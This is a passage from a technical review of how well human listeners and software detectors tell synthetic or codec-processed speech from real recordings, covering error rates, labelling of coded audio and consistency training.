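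Longer clips and unscripted speech made the real-or-synthetic task easier. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the follow-up couldn't separate the two effects. In the main test, every listener correctly identified the same six clips. All were real recordings with background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

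Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, removed such cues by cutting the breaths, clicks and background noise from all of their clips, human and synthetic. One group of 50 listeners heard human voices and generic AI voices, which didn't imitate anyone in particular. Another 50 heard the same human recordings and clones of those speakers.

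| Study | Synthetic speech | Recordings called real | Synthetic clips called synthetic | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 64.1% | 71.2% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues | clones | 67.4% | 60.8% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues | generic AI voices | 81% | 59% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues | clones | 62% | 42% | 0.10 |

The first two d′ values come from the overall percentages and the other two are averages over listeners, so small differences between the studies mean little.

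Two groups of listeners in Lavan and colleagues' tests heard the same human recordings, but one group judged 81% of them to be human and the other only 62%. The second group apparently doubted more of the real voices because it heard them alongside convincing clones. Detection rates therefore depend on the other clips in the test, as quality ratings do, so rates from separate tests don't show which codec is harder to detect.

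People may also be growing more likely to doubt real speech. Müller and Choong compared their results from 1,768 players with results from the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes had hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious rather than worse at hearing the artefacts of synthesis.

The fall in d′ from 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026 suggests that both changed. If players had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, about 80% at the new false-alarm rate. However, the comparison can't isolate a change in the listeners because the clips changed too. The newer game used 138 synthesis systems instead of 13, and some of its real speech came from collections that did not exist in 2021.

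Listeners' average d′ for Lavan and colleagues' clones was 0.10, which was not significantly above chance (zero), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.22. When Ivory and colleagues played the same clips to 172 people, they got 53.95% right, with a d′ of 0.20, which was significantly above chance. The two results are compatible, since 0.20 lies within the first study's interval, and the second group was large enough to reveal a small ability to tell clones from recordings.

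A chance-level result applies only to the listeners tested, with those clips and that amount of practice, and doesn't show that the reconstructed and recorded clips are the same. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training didn't help listeners tell AI voices from human ones, but their brain responses to the two began to differ.

None of these studies tested recordings that had only passed through a codec. A reconstruction copies the intonation of a real performance, while a clone's intonation comes from a model. Inflection was the cue that Barrington and colleagues' listeners mentioned most, so listeners who rely on it may find a reconstruction harder to detect than a clone. But low-rate codecs can add noise or roughness that a good clone lacks, so the only way to find out is to test the codec itself.

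### How a detector is trained and scored

A software detector scores how likely a clip is to be synthetic. Training uses many clips labelled as either bona fide (recorded from a person) or synthetic, and penalises the detector when it scores a recording as synthetic or a synthetic clip as real. A common design starts with XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 437,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, and adds a smaller network that converts its features into a score.

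For a particular codec, the evaluator can train a detector on originals and reconstructions from some speakers, test it on new clips from other speakers, and report its equal error rate (EER). If the files are properly matched, a low EER shows that the codec leaves a consistent trace.

Detectors can learn cues unrelated to speech. *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which detectors relied on how much silence the clips contained and did worse once the silence was removed.

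Garg and colleagues also measured how much a detector's accuracy depends on the recordings. They trained one on a single reader's speech and copies of it made with the HiFi-GAN vocoder, then tested it on other recordings and copies of them from 12 vocoders. Its EER was 1.22% on Japanese read speech, 9.08% on audiobooks and 17.17% on YouTube audio. A detector trained on copies from the WaveGlow vocoder instead did much worse, with an EER of 42.23% on YouTube audio. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) considers speech from unfamiliar generation methods a fundamental problem for detectors.

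The EER can also hide a failure, because the evaluator chooses the threshold after seeing the scores. Suppose a detector gives recordings scores around 0.2 and synthetic clips scores around 0.6, and its users set the threshold at 0.4. On a noisy phone line, every score rises by 0.3. The EER stays the same, because a threshold of 0.7 would now work as well as 0.4 did. But with the threshold still at 0.4, the detector would flag nearly every real call. An evaluation for practical use should also report the false alarm rate at a threshold fixed in advance.

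### How many alarms are right

Test sets often contain similar numbers of real and synthetic clips, but most speech that a bank or a phone network handles is probably real. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 calls are synthetic and that a detector gets 5% of each kind wrong. It catches 95 of the 100 synthetic calls and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Of its 590 alarms, only 95 are right, or 16%. In general,

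share of alarms that are right = p·H / [p·H + (1 − p)·F]

where p is the share of speech that is synthetic, H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. If half the calls were synthetic, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. With 1% synthetic, it would have to cut its false alarms from 5% to just under 1% for half of its alarms to be right. As King notes, every detector will flag some genuine speech, so the false alarm rate matters most where synthetic speech is rare.

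### Training detectors on codec-resynthesised speech

In some speech generators, a model produces a codec's code and the codec's decoder turns it into sound. The result is codec-generated speech. Codec-resynthesised speech is a real recording that has passed through a codec's encoder and decoder. The same kind of decoder produces both, so they may carry similar traces.

This is useful for training detectors, because many generators are private but anyone can run recordings through an open codec. *CodecFake+* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) passed about 43,000 recordings through each of 31 codec models from 21 families, which gave 1,262 hours of training speech labelled as fake. It then tested detectors on 850 real clips and 931 clips from 17 codec-based generators. One generator, MaskGCT, supplied 576 of the 931, and the rest came from demonstration pages published by the developers of the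 other 16.

| Training data | EER on codec-generated speech |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, an older collection of synthetic speech | 18.9% |
| All 31 codecs pooled | 50% |
| Codecs balanced by type of decoder | 11.9% |
| Four times as much balanced data | 10.9% |
| The larger balanced set plus ASVspoof 5, a newer collection | 8.1% |

The detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of only 0.12% on that collection's own test, but this good result on older kinds of synthetic speech didn't carry over to codec-generated speech. Codec-resynthesised speech helped only when the codecs were chosen carefully. The best result is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3.3% to 23.2%.

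The detector trained on all 31 codecs did no better than guessing. Other detectors were far better at telling reconstructed speech from recordings on the same clips, so the poor result reflects a failure of training rather than undetectable speech. As with listeners, a chance-level result applies only to the detector tested.

The type of decoder affected how well the detectors worked. MaskGCT's decoder resembles that of Vocos, while the rest of its codec is based on DAC. On one set of MaskGCT clips, detectors trained on speech resynthesised with Vocos had equal error rates of 0.26% and 0.40%, compared with 22.5% for a detector trained on speech resynthesised with DAC. This suggests that much of the trace the detectors pick up comes from the decoder, although their accuracy varied more on other clips.

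A detector trained on MaskGCT's speech made no errors on new MaskGCT clips based on the same collection of recordings, but its EER was 12.3% on MaskGCT clips based on a different collection. It had apparently learned features of the first collection as well as of the generator, so a codec test should also include recordings from a source the detector hasn't encountered.

### Does a coded recording count as fake?

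Chen and colleagues label codec-resynthesised speech as fake because they use it as a stand-in for codec-generated speech. But if people make calls through neural codecs, a detector trained this way may flag a real caller. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with clips from six speech generators and with real recordings, some of which they passed through four codecs.

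They first trained a detector on fakes and uncoded recordings. Its EER was 10.67% when the real speech in the test was uncoded and 22.06% when it had been through a codec. The EER was between 18% and 31% for real speech coded with EnCodec, Mimi and DAC, whose decoders had produced some of the training fakes, but 10.92% for XCodec2, which had produced none of them. The detector had evidently learned to associate traces of particular codecs with fake speech.

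Xiao and colleagues then trained new versions with about half of the real training clips passed through one codec. They labelled these clips as real for some versions and as fake for others. The table gives the EERs for two tests. The first uses uncoded recordings and fakes from the generator that uses the same codec. The second uses real speech coded with that codec and fakes from all six generators.

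| Codec | Test | No coded speech in training | Labelled real | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | its generator's fakes | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| | coded real speech | 24.5% | 6.6% | 36.8% |
| DAC | its generator's fakes | 5.5% | 3.1% | 10.3% |
| | coded real speech | 17.8% | 8.5% | 28.2% |
| Mimi | its generator's fakes | 7.5% | 14.3% | 6.2% |
| | coded real speech | 31.0% | 13.2% | 36.5% |
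| XCodec2 | its generator's fakes | 23.8% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| | coded real speech | 10.9% | 10.0% | 14.3% |

For EnCodec and DAC, codecs built for compression, labelling coded recordings as real greatly reduced errors on real speech without making the matching fakes harder to detect. For Mimi and XCodec2, designed more for speech generation, the same label made the matching fakes harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the better label depends on the codec's purpose.

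The case for the "fake" label is weaker than for the "real" one. The "fake" label lowered the EER on the matching generator's fakes for three of the four codecs, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. With a second detector design, it helped only for XCodec2. It also raised errors on real speech from the same codec in every row of the table.

Researchers disagree about whether to label coded speech as genuine or synthetic, partly because they use the test for different purposes. For a bank that wants to know whether a person is speaking, a customer's coded call is genuine, but developers testing whether their codec's output can be told from a recording would label the same clip synthetic. Chen and colleagues accept that definitions vary with the purpose, and they note that ASVspoof 5 applies EnCodec to both real and fake clips. It is therefore hard to interpret an error rate without knowing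 how coded recordings were labelled.

### How codec compression affects existing detectors

In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) passed real and fake clips from three collections through seven neural codecs and ran seven existing detectors on the results. They kept each clip's label after coding, so a coded real clip still counted as real. One detector, XLS-R-2B, was excellent on uncoded speech and much worse on coded speech.

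| Collection | Uncoded EER | Average EER over seven codecs |
|---|---|---|
| FoR | 1.01% | 51.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 1.32% | 27.8% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 30.2% |

XLS-R-2B is one of three detectors in the test that were trained to treat codec-resynthesised speech as fake. Averaged over the collections, the EER of these three rose from 2.5% to 31.2%, while that of the other four rose from 22.0% to 26.7%. The detectors trained on codec-resynthesised speech thus lost much more accuracy, but the others were less accurate to begin with. Heavy conventional compression also raised XLS-R-2B's EER, which on FoR was 35.7% after compression with MP3, AAC or Opus at 12 kbps and 1.06% at 96 kbps.

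Abdullah and colleagues suggest that detectors mistake coded recordings for fakes. This is plausible, and Xiao and colleagues' results support it, but the EER alone can't confirm it because it doesn't show which kind of clip was scored differently.

Their remedy is consistency training. For each training clip, the detector processes both the original and a coded version, and training penalises differences between its internal features for the two:

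loss = classification loss + 0.7 × (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢᶜ‖₁

where zᵢ and zᵢᶜ are the features of the original and the coded version of clip i, and N is the number of clips. The classification loss still rewards the detector for separating real from fake. The second term discourages it from using anything that coding changes.

The new detector's average EER on coded speech was 12.77%, compared with 28.67% for the seven existing detectors. Comparing it with the same detector trained on uncoded speech without the consistency term better indicates what the method contributed.

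| Collection | Without consistency training, uncoded | Coded | With consistency training, uncoded | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoR | 11.4% | 41.9% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| In-the-Wild | 8.3% | 23.5% | 18.0% | 23.4% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.3% | 6.9% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from FoR. On In-the-Wild, which contains real and fake clips of public figures, consistency training did not change the errors on coded speech and more than doubled those on uncoded speech.

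On codec-generated speech, consistency training raised the EER from 21.8% to 31.3% for the CodecFake+ clips but lowered it from 29.4% to 23.1% for Xiao and colleagues' clips. XLS-R-2B, so far the best detector of codec-generated speech, had EERs below 4% on both sets, but it is also one of the worst at handling coded recordings.

### Quality scores and detection errors on the same clips

A few studies measured both quality and detection on the same speech. Chen and colleagues found that real recordings had an average UTMOS score of 4.027, and the same recordings averaged 4.028 after passing through BigCodec, one of the 31 codec models. UTMOS averages therefore can't be used to tell whether a recording has been through BigCodec. Among the speech generators, SimpleSpeech 1 and 2 scored above 4.15 and were consistently among the hardest to detect. This may be because their type of quantizer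 was rare in the detectors' training data, rather than because of their quality. Detectors trained on speech from SQ-Codec, the codec that SimpleSpeech uses, did better on them.

Garg and colleagues report that UTMOS correlates with their detector's EER at 0.74 on celebrity speech and 0.58 on YouTube audio. Better-sounding synthetic speech was usually harder to detect, but the correlations are imperfect, so some clips that sound good are still easy to detect.

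*Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) reports a similar result for human listeners. Its fakes had a predicted naturalness of 3.69 out of 5, higher than the fakes in two other collections, and listeners judged 61.9% of them to be real. There were only 32 listeners, and each heard one fake from the collection, so the margin of error is at least 17 percentage points.

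Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to rate 20 clips and mark any parts that sounded artificial. The listeners rated fully synthetic clips about 1.5 standard deviations below real ones, but marked only 8.3% of the synthetic speech as artificial, compared with 3.6% of the real speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that listeners noticed a difference without recognising what it meant.

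The marking task probably exaggerates that gap. A listener who suspected a whole clip could place a single flag, which covered less than half a second, and the rest of the clip would count as missed. Each of the five fully synthetic clips was marked somewhere by at least one listener, but so was one of the five real clips. Asking listeners whether each clip is real or synthetic, alongside the ratings, would show how much of the difference they can use to tell the two apart.
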